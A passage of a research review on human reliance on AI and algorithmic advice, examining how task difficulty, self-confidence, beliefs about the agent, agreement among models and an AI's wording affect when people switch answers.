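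When the advice is correct, its distance from the initial estimate equals the person's error, so difficulty and distance tend to increase together. Researchers could separate them by always placing the advice at a fixed distance from the initial estimate, such as 20% above it, but this would introduce a different confound because the quality of the advice would then depend on the quality of the initial estimate.

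### Hard questions and questions without a right answer

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues covers far more people than any of these experiments, combining 346 results from 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The meta-analysis does not compare easy tasks with hard ones, although readers could mistake one of its comparisons for that.

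Bailey and colleagues separated objective estimates, which have one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, from subjective or uncertain ones, which may not, such as a rating of a service provider. When the adviser's description indicated neither high nor low quality, people gave the advice an average weight of 0.35 for objective estimates and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones.

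This is a large gap, but it does not measure the effect of difficulty. Counting the coins in a jar by eye is very hard even though there is a correct answer, while rating a hotel has no correct answer but may be easy. People may also have a different reason to take advice on subjective questions. If an answer is right only to the extent that others agree with it, another person's opinion is part of what makes it right. Bailey and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they say uncertain questions may also reduce people's confidence, which would bring the result closer to an effect of difficulty.

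The evidence is mixed. Bailey and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Swol (2011) in which people took more advice on a mentally demanding factual estimate than on a matter of personal taste. Their own comparison is between different experiments, which may differ in other ways. In three experiments on forecasting coffee sales, which they classed as uncertain, the weight given to advice was between 0.51 and 0.68. In an experiment on rental prices, which they classed as objective, it was 0.43 for students but 0.58 for older adults.

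The overall average may also be slightly too high. Statistical checks suggested that some studies with low weights were missing from the published literature, and Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias. They found no significant sign of it in the results for neutrally described advisers, which are the results used to compare objective and uncertain estimates.

### How large and how secure the effect is

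Two experiments with AI advice looked for signs of difficulty in cases where the person and the AI disagreed, but did not control how difficult the task was. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to detect lies from transcripts and then saw an AI system's guess. They switched in about 21% of cases. They were more likely to switch when they found a transcript difficult, and less likely when they were confident in their own guess. This supports the idea that perceived difficulty matters, but a difficulty rating may reflect the person as much as the transcript. People who find every transcript difficult may also be generally willing to take advice.

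In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched in 42.9% of disagreements, but they were 18% less likely to switch when they took twice as long over their initial decision. If people take longer over difficult items, this seems to conflict with the idea that harder tasks produce more switching. However, people who have thought for a long time may feel more committed to their answer or may have found better reasons for it, so decision time is a poor substitute for a direct measure of difficulty.

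Ha and colleagues provide the best available estimate of the effect's size for an AI agent when experimenters set the difficulty, a difference of 7 percentage points. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). They registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, but departed from the plan by removing 16 participants who had not tagged a single relevant post. They had good reason to, since these people had evidently not followed the instructions, but a result so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 can depend on such choices.

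A study with about 150 people in each group, like the search experiment, has only slightly more than an even chance of detecting an effect this small. Researchers would need around 280 people per group to raise that chance to 80%. They would need fewer if each participant worked on both easy and hard items, because differences between people would then matter less.

It is fairly safe to expect more changed decisions on hard items when the agent is equally good at easy and hard ones. Herse and colleagues observed this in all three of their conditions. Even if difficulty does not affect how users treat advice, they will switch more often on hard items if they make more mistakes on them and can recognise good advice to some extent. It is much less certain that difficulty makes people more willing to accept a given piece of advice. The small difference in the search experiment does not settle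 this, because participants also had more to gain from using the suggestions.

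## How self-confidence governs the decision to switch

The usual explanation for any effect of difficulty on switching has two steps. A hard item makes people less sure of their own answer, and people who are less sure find advice more persuasive. If this is right, a hard task that leaves people confident should not make them switch more often, however many mistakes they make. Either step may fail, because people may not notice that an item is hard, or may notice and still prefer their own answer.

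### Comparing trust with self-confidence

The idea comes from research on industrial automation. In a 1994 study of people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators weigh their trust in an automatic controller against their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) summarise the idea in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, writing that users whose self-confidence exceeds their trust will often forgo the automation.

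*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral dissertation with the same title as the 1994 article, reports four experiments with such a plant. Operators rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked, and chose how much to use three automatic controllers, which sometimes developed faults. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the controllers. The biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

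These percentages do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone. Operators also tended to stay with whichever form of control they were already using, as Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They turned the idea into a formula:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, operators' trust in the automation and confidence in their own manual control change gradually as they learn how well each performs. At each step, their new preference between the two is halfway between the old preference and the latest difference in perceived capability, plus some random variation. Operators switch only when this preference passes a threshold, which Gao and Lee set at 0.27 on a scale where 1 stands for full capability.

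Suppose an operator is using the automation and has a preference of 0.4 for it when a fault makes it seem 0.4 worse than manual control. The preference falls to 0, then −0.2, then −0.3, and the operator takes over only at the third step. At the second step, the operator already has more self-confidence than trust but still leaves the automation running. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in data from 24 operators, although Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data.

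The rule resembles the benchmark for a justified change, but it uses the user's beliefs about the two accuracies instead of the accuracies themselves. Suppose a user expects the agent to be right 70% of the time, whatever the difficulty of the item. If the user is 90% sure of their answer on an easy item and 60% sure on a hard one, then under the rule they keep their answer on the easy item and switch on the hard one. If their beliefs are accurate, both choices are justified.

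According to Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, what people do depends on workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation, as well as on trust and self-confidence. The paper also describes drivers whose workload increased because they had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves. The difference between trust and self-confidence cannot represent this situation, because it is the same whether both are high or both are low.

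An operator who chooses between automatic and manual control can hand over control without admitting a mistake. A user in a judge-advisor experiment has already recorded an answer and must abandon it to switch, so the user's trust may need to exceed their self-confidence by more than an operator's would.

### Testing the two steps

*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (Wang and Du, 2018) tested how task difficulty is linked to advice-taking in a judge-advisor experiment with advice between people. In the paper's second study, 94 participants estimated the number of coins in a glass from six photographs. The photographs were blurred for 49 participants and clear for the other 45. Participants answered five questions about their confidence in their estimates before they saw any advice. They then saw the advice, estimated again and rated their trust in the advice.

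| | Blurred photographs | Clear photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence before advice (0–6) | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Trust in the advice (0–6) | 3.40 | 3.37 |
| Average weight of advice | 0.45 | 0.36 |

As the proposed chain predicts, participants who saw blurred photographs were less confident and moved further towards the advice, while trust was almost the same in both groups. But the difference in the weight of advice was only just statistically significant, and first estimates from the blurred photographs were not clearly less accurate (p = 0.07).

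Wang and Du then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They first estimated how much blur lowered self-confidence, which was 0.50 points. They then estimated how the weight of advice varied with self-confidence among people with the same trust and the same kind of photograph. Each additional point of confidence went with a weight 0.05 lower. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

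indirect effect through self-confidence = −0.50 × −0.05 = 0.025

Based on the rounded published figures, self-confidence seems to account for a little over a quarter of the 0.09 difference between the groups, and trust for about 0.01. Neither accounts for the remaining difference of about 0.06, although this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Wang and Du estimated the precision of the indirect effect by recalculating it on 5,000 random samples drawn from their own data. The 95% interval for self-confidence ran from 0.00 to 0.07. They count this as significant, so the lower end was presumably just above zero before rounding. A slightly different group of participants could easily have produced a different result. The interval for self-confidence and trust together included zero.

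More participants would narrow the interval, but they would not show whether lower confidence makes people more receptive to advice. Wang and Du randomly assigned people to blurred or clear photographs, so they can attribute the drop in confidence to the blur. They did not randomly assign confidence itself. People can see that a suggestion of 500 coins is far too high when the photograph is clear, but they cannot check it when the photograph is blurred. Blur could therefore make people both less confident and more receptive to advice, without one causing the other. In that case, the mediation analysis would still show an indirect effect through self-confidence.

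The third study by Wang and Du changed trust instead. Participants learned that their adviser was either a trained expert or an untrained novice. Trust averaged 3.88 for the expert and 1.75 for the novice, while self-confidence hardly differed. The weight of advice was 0.51 for the expert and 0.20 for the novice, a difference more than three times as large as the one blur produced. However, the expert's advice was also more accurate, and participants may have noticed. The two studies suggest that trust and self-confidence can change separately. All the advice appeared to come from people, so neither study shows how large the effects would be with an AI agent.

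Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, examined the same steps with optional automated aids. In the first of three experiments, participants managed a simulated warehouse under a lighter or heavier workload. Those with more trust and less self-confidence used the automation more, but the heavier workload neither increased automation use nor lowered self-confidence. This is compatible with the two-step explanation, because a task should not make people seek help unless they experience it as a threat to their own performance.

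In Patton's second experiment, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels, which suggests that a difference in difficulty may have to be obvious to affect behaviour. Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the experiment cannot show whether self-confidence fell as the task became harder. The third experiment changed how difficult the task seemed without changing its actual difficulty. Perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence both affected use of the aid.

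In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, participants were also less confident on hard trials, where their ratings averaged about 63, than on easy ones, where they averaged 71.1. But on easy trials, confidence averaged 79.6 when participants' answers matched the advice and 62.5 when they did not, so the ratings are a poor measure of confidence before advice.

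### Self-confidence and beliefs about the agent

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with ten trials of each task. A simulated AI assistant was right in 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. Before each trial, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right and how confident they were in their own ability. They then chose to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and afterwards saw the correct answer.

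The two ratings had separate effects. In a model that included both, a rise from 0 to 100 in belief in the assistant's accuracy increased the log-odds of delegating by 1.92, while the same rise in self-confidence reduced them by 1.54. For a participant with an even chance of delegating, a belief rating 10 points higher would raise that chance to about 55%, and a self-confidence rating 10 points higher would lower it to about 46%.

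Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI drive delegation more than self-confidence does. Their estimates support this only weakly, because the two effects are similar in size and each has a standard error of about 0.3. The coefficients are not far from equal and opposite, which is what they would be if people acted only on the difference between their trust in the AI and their self-confidence.

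The paper is inconsistent about the effect of self-confidence on its own. It reports a clear negative effect (−1.08, p = 0.001), but its discussion calls the effect mixed and robust only after accounting for beliefs. A weaker effect would make sense if people who find a task easy also expect it to be easy for the AI. Their self-confidence would then discourage delegation while their belief in the AI encouraged it, and a model that omitted beliefs would combine the two effects.

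Participants were also slow to change their beliefs about the assistant. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian learner, who adjusts a belief by exactly as much as new evidence warrants. The firmer the initial belief, the smaller the adjustment. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from nine earlier answers. After one wrong answer, the Bayesian learner would lower the estimate by 60 / (9 + 1) = 6 points, to 54%. Participants adjusted their estimates by about half as much, which here would leave them at 57%.

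Participants also carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. A participant who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of another. The lower figure comes from the model that gives each participant their own baseline, which better separates carry-over from a general habit of giving high ratings. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard may be too strict, because the same assistant performed all three tasks and users could reasonably use its performance on one to judge how it might do on the next.

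A user can judge their own ability well and still compare it poorly with the agent's because their belief about the agent is out of date. However, the experiment measured delegation. Participants decided who would answer before giving an answer of their own, so the results do not show how often they would have changed a recorded decision.

### When self-confidence is a poor guide

Comparing trust with self-confidence leads to good decisions only if self-confidence reflects how likely the user is to be right, which it often does imperfectly. The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones. Patton cites earlier work showing that people often overestimate their abilities, especially on difficult tasks, and suggests that this leads them to misjudge how much they need automation.

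The effect can arise just because confidence changes too little from one item to the next. Someone who claimed to be 75% sure of every answer would be overconfident on items where they were right 60% of the time and underconfident on items where they were right 95% of the time. The table shows what happens if confidence responds to difficulty, but not enough, assuming that the user knows the agent's accuracy exactly and compares it with their own confidence.

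| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| User's accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| User's self-confidence | 85% | 75% |
| Agent's accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Justified response to a disagreement | Keep | Switch |
| What the user does | Switch | Keep |

The user relies too little on the agent when the item is hard and too much when it is easy, which is the opposite of what Gino and Moore concluded about advice between people. This can be true even if people switch more often on hard items than on easy ones, because they may still switch less often on hard items than they should.

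Overconfidence can also keep users from acting on useful differences in their own confidence. Suppose a user is right on 75% of the items in the half they feel surer about and 55% in the other half, while the agent is right on 70% in both. If the user switched to the agent's answer only in the less sure half, they would be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 65% alone and 70% when always following the agent. But suppose the user states 95% confidence in the first half and 75% in the second. Confidence is still higher where the user is more accurate, so metacognitive sensitivity is intact. However, both ratings exceed the agent's 70% accuracy, so the user never switches and remains at 65%.

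Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, studied people who may overrate their own knowledge. Their 529 participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly order either a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. Each diner gains in the short run by ordering the expensive dish, but all three do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Each participant played with two simulated diners, and an assistant called the Dining Guru recommended an order to participants who moved the mouse over it.

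Before playing, participants rated their familiarity with this kind of game. After a training session, they took an 11-question test of their understanding. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test (−0.30 in standardised units, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). They also followed the assistant less (−0.29), although they reported trusting it more (0.24). Test scores had no direct effect on following advice.

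People with more trust in the assistant followed less of its advice, perhaps because they thought even more highly of themselves. This explanation is consistent with the comparison rule, and Schaffer and colleagues suggest it. They also suggest that some participants may have exaggerated their trust out of politeness. A third possibility is that some people choose high ratings on any questionnaire, which would link claimed familiarity with stated trust even if neither reflected a real belief.

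Ignoring the assistant was usually a mistake. Participants made the best move 59% of the time, while the assistant recommended it 78% of the time without added errors and 60% in its worst version. Among the quarter of participants who claimed the least familiarity, explaining the advice raised the share they followed from about 30% to 40%. Explanations did not raise that share among those who claimed the most familiarity, and made them less aware of the state of the game.

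However, familiarity is only a proxy for self-confidence. Participants also did not record a decision before seeing the advice, and those who claimed more familiarity consulted the assistant less often. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* likewise reports that overconfident people ask for less advice from both human and AI advisers. These two findings concern whether people ask for advice, which is a different decision from whether they reject advice they have already received.

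Overrating one's knowledge of a subject might also explain a result in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*. In that judge-advisor experiment, 216 people in the United Kingdom judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match. They saw a machine-learning model's answer whenever it differed from their own.

| | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Initial decisions that were right | 63% | 46% |
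| Disagreements in which the agent was right | 53% | 69% |
| Switch rate | 54% | 38% |
| Accuracy after advice, in disagreements | 50% | 46% |

Participants were less accurate on football than on medicine, and the agent was more often right when it disagreed with them on football, yet they switched less often there. Always switching on football would have made them right in 69% of the disagreements. They may have felt that they understood football, or thought that a computer was better suited to medicine. Self-confidence in individual answers does not fully explain the gap, because the switch rates for the two topics still differed by 18 percentage points after the analysis controlled for it.

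### Differences between people and between items

If the proposed explanation for the effect of difficulty is right, the same person should switch more on items they doubt than on items they feel sure of. Comparing generally confident people with less confident ones does not test this.

The two relationships can look different in the same data. Suppose Ana is 90% confident on easy items and 70% on hard ones, while Ben is 60% confident on easy items and 40% on hard ones. When they disagree with the AI, both switch 20% of the time on easy items and 40% on hard ones. If disagreements are equally common on easy and hard items, Ana's average confidence is 80% and Ben's is 50%, but both switch 30% of the time overall. A researcher who compared only their averages would conclude that self-confidence has no effect, even though each of them switches twice as often on the items where they are less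 confident.

In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, confidence before advice did not correlate with taking advice, but in an exploratory model that accounted for differences between participants, lower confidence was associated with taking more. General confidence may have the opposite effect. *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* describes an earlier study in which people with higher initial self-confidence were more influenced by advice, perhaps because they transferred their own confidence to it.

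In Wang and Du's photograph study, each participant gave one set of confidence ratings for all six photographs. The analysis therefore shows that less confident participants gave advice more weight than more confident ones did, but it does not show whether participants gave advice more weight on the photographs they found hardest.

Several experiments come closer to comparing items. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* modeled switching using the confidence rating from each of 2,669 disagreements. Each extra point of confidence on the 100-point scale lowered the chance of switching by 0.49 percentage points. The model allowed some participants to switch more than others overall, but its estimate still drew partly on comparisons between confident and unconfident people, so it did not fully isolate differences between items. Researchers can isolate those differences by subtracting each participant's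 average confidence from that participant's ratings.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* used a different measure, a range that participants gave around each estimate of a patient's risk. A wider range indicated more uncertainty. In a preplanned analysis, participants revised their estimates more after advice from an algorithm when their initial range was wider. The dot experiment by Zonca and colleagues, in which participants responded to changes in their own confidence, is consistent with this result.

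In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made visual judgements and then received advice from another person or an algorithm. They reversed 29.51% of the choices that the advice contradicted, and did so more often on harder trials and when their first choice was wrong. They may have reversed wrong choices more often because they were less confident in them, or because they reconsidered their impression of the image.

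Even a careful comparison of one person's responses to different items cannot establish whether low confidence causes switching, because people usually find the advice hardest to judge on the items they are unsure about. Experiments can separate low confidence from difficulty in judging the advice by changing people's self-confidence while keeping the items and the advice the same.

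## What people believe about the agent when the task is hard

Users who are unsure of their own answer have a reason to switch only if the agent is likely to do better. The effect of difficulty therefore depends partly on whether users expect the agent to struggle on hard items too. They often have to guess, because they may know nothing about its past performance and may learn the right answer late or never.

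### The same advice from an algorithm and from a crowd

Bogert and colleagues studied these expectations in three preregistered online experiments with about 1,500 participants in total. Participants estimated how many people were in each of ten photographs, saw advice and estimated again. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people, and each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one. The advice was labeled as coming either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. The number was the same under both labels, so any difference in its influence had to come from what participants believed about the source.

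In Experiment 1, the weight of advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones in the baseline model. In a model that separated advice labelled as coming from a crowd from advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, the increase was about 0.13 for the crowd and 0.17 for the algorithm. The increase was 0.036 larger for the algorithm, and this difference was almost the same in the other two experiments (0.038 and 0.037).

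None of the three estimates is strong evidence on its own, with p-values between 0.028 and 0.037. Pooling them gives an estimate of about 0.037, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.06. This effect is small. If someone guesses 600 for a crowd of 1,000 and the advice is correct, an extra weight of 0.037 on the advice moves their estimate by about 15 people. Most of the extra weight people gave to advice on hard photographs went equally to both sources.

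In Experiment 2, each participant saw both labels. Participants showed no clear preference for the algorithm on easy photographs (0.027, not statistically significant), so their overall preference for it came mainly from the hard ones. Perhaps they thought that people could count a small group but would lose track in a large crowd, while software would not. This is an interpretation, because Bogert and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they expected each source to be. The researchers also point out that the task was tedious, which may have made an algorithm more appealing.

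The advice in the first two experiments was always correct. In Experiment 3, half of it was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was slightly larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). They still gave the algorithm extra weight on hard photographs.

Participants may have recognised bad advice only on the easy photographs. The published interaction between advice quality and difficulty is −0.146, which would cancel the whole advantage of good advice on hard photographs if all these coefficients come from the same model. This would make sense, because people can check a suggested number by eye against a small group, but with a large crowd they have little to go on except what they believe about the source of the advice.

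### Conflicting results on difficulty

Other experiments had different results. Bogert and colleagues report that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that difficulty had no effect on people's preference for algorithms, and that Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), who studied forecasters, found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues reply that they varied difficulty more strongly and more precisely. That may explain why Logg, Minson and Moore found no effect, but it does not easily explain why Abeliuk and colleagues found the opposite effect.

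The kind of task may matter more. Software counting heads in a packed stadium is easy to imagine, but its ability to predict an uncertain event is less obvious. If people's reliance on an algorithm depends on how much they think a particular difficulty affects it, harder tasks could raise reliance in one setting and lower it in another. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

In a later experiment, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 people 18 word puzzles each (*Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*). For each puzzle, participants saw three words, such as "base", "room" and "bowling", and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("ball"). Half the advice they received was right, and the other half fitted only two of the three words. Participants changed 31% of their answers when the advice was labelled as coming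 from an algorithm and 18% when it was labelled as coming from a crowd.

The algorithm group also finished with fewer right answers (66.5% against 79.7%), but the published counts imply that there was already a large gap in accuracy between the two groups before they saw any advice. The paper nevertheless presents the final difference as a drawback of algorithmic advice. The table includes the rates calculated from the published counts.

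| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 59% | 73% |
| Right after advice | 67% | 80% |
| Changed their answer | 31% | 18% |
| Changed a wrong first answer | 68% | 60% |
| Changed a right first answer | 6% | 3% |

Advice improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the algorithm group and 7 in the crowd group, so the algorithm label did not make the advice less useful overall. The raw gap of 13 points in how often the groups changed their answers exaggerates the label's effect, because the algorithm group had more mistakes to correct. If both groups had started with 65% right answers and changed right and wrong ones at the rates in the table, the algorithm group would have changed about 27% of its answers and the crowd group about 23%. The label still seems to have mattered, since it nearly doubled the odds of a change in a regression that controlled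 for whether the first answer was right.

The groups may have differed by chance, or people who expected help from an algorithm may have put less effort into their first answers. The first photograph experiment gives a hint of lower effort, because participants with the algorithm label spent slightly less time per question overall, but not on the first question.

The puzzles had three levels of difficulty, and the algorithm group changed more answers at all three. The paper reports no test of whether the gap grew with difficulty, so it neither supports nor contradicts the photograph experiments on that point. Participants who changed an answer also didn't always switch to the adviser's. In a third of the puzzles, they saw only a probability that their first answer was right, and in another third they could get advice only by paying for it.

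### How confident an AI seems

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming measured beliefs about the agent more directly in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. Participants watched another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. After each decision, they rated how confident the person or robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. The experimenters generated the person's and the robot's answers and response times in the same way, and neither reported a confidence level.

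In Experiment 1, with 113 participants, the robot's average rating was 54 and the person's was 46. A similar gap appeared when the experimenters removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a computer algorithm. The gap shrank to 4 points when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population. The ratings did not differ significantly overall when the task was to judge emotions from faces, perhaps because participants did not expect machines to be good at it.

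Participants also rated both agents as less confident when the pattern was fainter, but from the clearest to the faintest pattern, the ratings fell by about 4 points for the robot and 8 for the person. Participants therefore seem to have assumed that hard images affect a machine less than they affect a person. Bogert and colleagues' results suggest the same belief, although perceived confidence is not quite the same as accuracy.

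Experiment 7 tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause such impressions. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then watched both perform at 65% and rated how confident each one seemed. The algorithm that had done better earlier received an average rating of 59 and the other 55, so earlier performance slightly affected how people interpreted identical behaviour. Experience can also partly correct a false impression. In Experiment 1, the gap between robot and person narrowed as participants saw more decisions.

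In Experiment 5, 52 participants reversed 29.5% of the choices that advice contradicted. The odds of a reversal were almost four times as high when the advice came from an algorithm as when it came from another person, although both were equally accurate by design.

Colombatto and Fleming report that participants reversed wrong first choices more often on harder trials, but did not reverse right ones more often. However, the direction of the effect on wrong choices is uncertain. According to the methods section, difficulty was measured by how visible the pattern was, with higher values for easier trials, and the coefficient for wrong first choices is positive (0.18). If the analysis used that scale, participants corrected mistakes more often on easier trials, perhaps because the advice made them reconsider something they had partly seen. When the first choice was right, the coefficient was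 close to zero (−0.02), so difficulty made little difference whichever way the scale ran.

### Judging an agent by the items that feel easy

Without feedback, users can still compare the agent's answers with their own. If the agent contradicts them on a question they feel sure about, they will probably think it is unreliable. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether such impressions affect what people do later on questions they are unsure about.

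The 301 participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases, but most had been wrong on 6 of them. Each participant worked with one of three simulated models, each of which was right on a different set of 14 of the 20 cases.

| Model | Cases where it agreed with most people | Right where most people were right (14 cases) | Right where most people were wrong (6 cases) |
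|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Participants then saw ten cases on which people had felt unsure, and all three models made the same predictions for these. Participants who had worked with the high-agreement model switched to its answer more often than those with the low-agreement model, by about half a standard deviation. This held both when the model was right and when it was wrong. They also wrongly believed that it had been more accurate on the first 20 cases.

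Participants relied least on the low-agreement model, the only one that was right in all six cases where most people were wrong. Agreement is a reasonable guide to a model's accuracy if people are nearly always right when they feel sure, but these participants were not. A model that makes the same mistakes as its user looks accurate to that user but cannot correct those mistakes. The low-agreement model could correct them, but it was also wrong in six cases where most people were right, so participants would have needed some way to tell when it was right to disagree with them.

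Agreement on easy items can mislead even a user who judges those items well. Suppose the user and two agents are each right on 95% of easy items, with independent errors. Each agent then agrees with the user on about 90% of those items. On hard items, however, one agent may be right 80% of the time, the other 55%, and the user 60%. The user should then switch to the first agent's answer but not to the second's, yet cannot tell from agreement on easy items which agent is which.

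People can also make the opposite mistake. Some models fail on visual questions that people find trivial, and a user who notices this may reject the same model's advice on a hard problem that it handles well.

In their second experiment, with 466 participants, Lu and Yin told people the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before they moved on. Participants relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect overall. With the 80% model, participants who had often agreed with it tended to switch slightly less, though this difference could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that someone who learns that a model was usually right despite contradicting them may begin to doubt their own ability.

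An overall accuracy figure therefore seems to replace a poor clue with a better one. But participants applied the figure to cases they felt unsure about, even though it describes the cases that people felt sure about. In this experiment the model was right on 70% of the later cases, whatever figure participants had seen.

A third experiment varied whether people felt sure when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on items they felt sure about lowered people's later reliance on it only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. If they had mostly been unsure when they agreed, these disagreements made no clear difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own ability at a task may miss this warning sign. The result is less secure than the first because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, and Lu and Yin dropped about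 a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

### Agreement between several agents

A user who consults several AI systems can also treat agreement among them as a sign that they are right. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants to predict reoffending, speed-dating outcomes and whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants got advice from one, three or five models, each right on 70% of the cases. With five models, they switched to the majority's answer much more often when all five agreed than when they were split.

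| How the five models divided | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting model clearly lowered the switch rate in the reoffending and dating tasks, but the drop in the income task was not significant. When the models split three against two, advice did not measurably improve accuracy in any task, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion.

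Unanimous advice is stronger evidence if the models make independent mistakes. Suppose a user is right 64% of the time, the study's average before advice, and three independent models are each right 70% of the time. When all three contradict the user, they are right about 88% of the time. But the models in the study were not independent. They came from a single random forest, a collection of decision trees built from random samples of the same data, so they probably shared many errors.

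The results from the three-model panels fit this. When a unanimous panel contradicted participants in the income task, they switched 84% of the time, but only 57% of their final answers, switched or kept, were right. The panel was right in at most 73% of these cases, even if every answer participants kept was wrong. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when a unanimous panel was wrong, compared with 60% when the panel was divided.

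These comparisons do not isolate the effect of unanimity, because the experimenters did not choose when the models would agree. The models probably agreed more often on clearer cases, which may also have been easier for people. The study did not vary difficulty separately, so it cannot show whether people rely more on a consensus when they find a case hard.

### Agents that seem to understand the user

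Users may also form beliefs about an agent from the way it addresses them. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) asked 462 working adults to choose the more populous country in each of six pairs. The AI always recommended the country the participant had not chosen. For half the participants, it also acknowledged their view, described their choice as understandable and used a warmer tone. The other half received the same recommendation in neutral wording.

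| | Neutral wording | Socially attentive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to a right one | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Switched from a right answer to a wrong one | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The attentive wording made people switch more often in both situations, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In signal detection terms, participants' reluctance to take advice fell from about 0.67 to 0.36, while their discrimination between right and wrong advice stayed low, at about 0.1 and 0.2. Their first answers were right 64% of the time, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. At the rates in the table, advice lowered their accuracy by about 6 percentage points with neutral wording and 7 with attentive wording.

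Participants who saw the AI as more socially perceptive also tended to consider its information more reliable. Mizrak and colleagues measured both beliefs after the decisions, so the researchers cannot establish that one belief led to the other or that either caused the switching. The attentive messages also differed from the neutral ones in several ways, including length, any of which could have produced the effect. An agent that contradicts every answer is also unusual, and users might come to distrust it over a longer series of decisions.

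A human appearance may matter less than attentive wording. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave faces, names and a conversational tone to a panel of three models, the switch rate hardly changed for income (64% to 63%) or reoffending (40% to 41%). The rise from 45% to 52% for dating was not significant. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Mizrak and colleagues found.

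## When difficulty leads people to follow wrong advice

People who change more answers on hard items become more accurate only if enough of the changes are corrections. The results so far are mixed. Colombatto and Fleming's participants reversed wrong first choices more often than right ones, but in Ha and colleagues' map search, a larger share of the suggestions people accepted were irrelevant when the task was hard.

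Difficulty can increase overreliance in two ways. Users may be unable to tell that a recommendation is wrong, however closely they examine it. Or they may be able to find the error but feel that looking for it is not worth the effort.

### The cost of checking

A user who accepts every recommendation without checking is right exactly as often as the agent. Checking improves on this only when the agent is wrong and the user then finds the right answer. If checking never leads the user to reject right advice, its average benefit is

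benefit of checking = (1 − q) × d × V

where q is the agent's accuracy, d is the chance that checking a wrong recommendation leads the user to the right answer, and V is what a right answer is worth to the user. Checking pays if this benefit exceeds its cost in time and effort. A harder item usually raises the cost and may lower d, while accepting the recommendation takes no more effort than before. A more accurate agent also makes checking less worthwhile, because there are fewer errors to find. On this account, users can overrely without having low self-confidence.

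The effort of checking advice probably matters less in a judge-advisor experiment, where users work out an answer before they see the advice. If the advice differs from their answer, they can notice a possible error without extra effort. Users who see the recommendation first can skip working out their own answer.

### Five experiments with mazes

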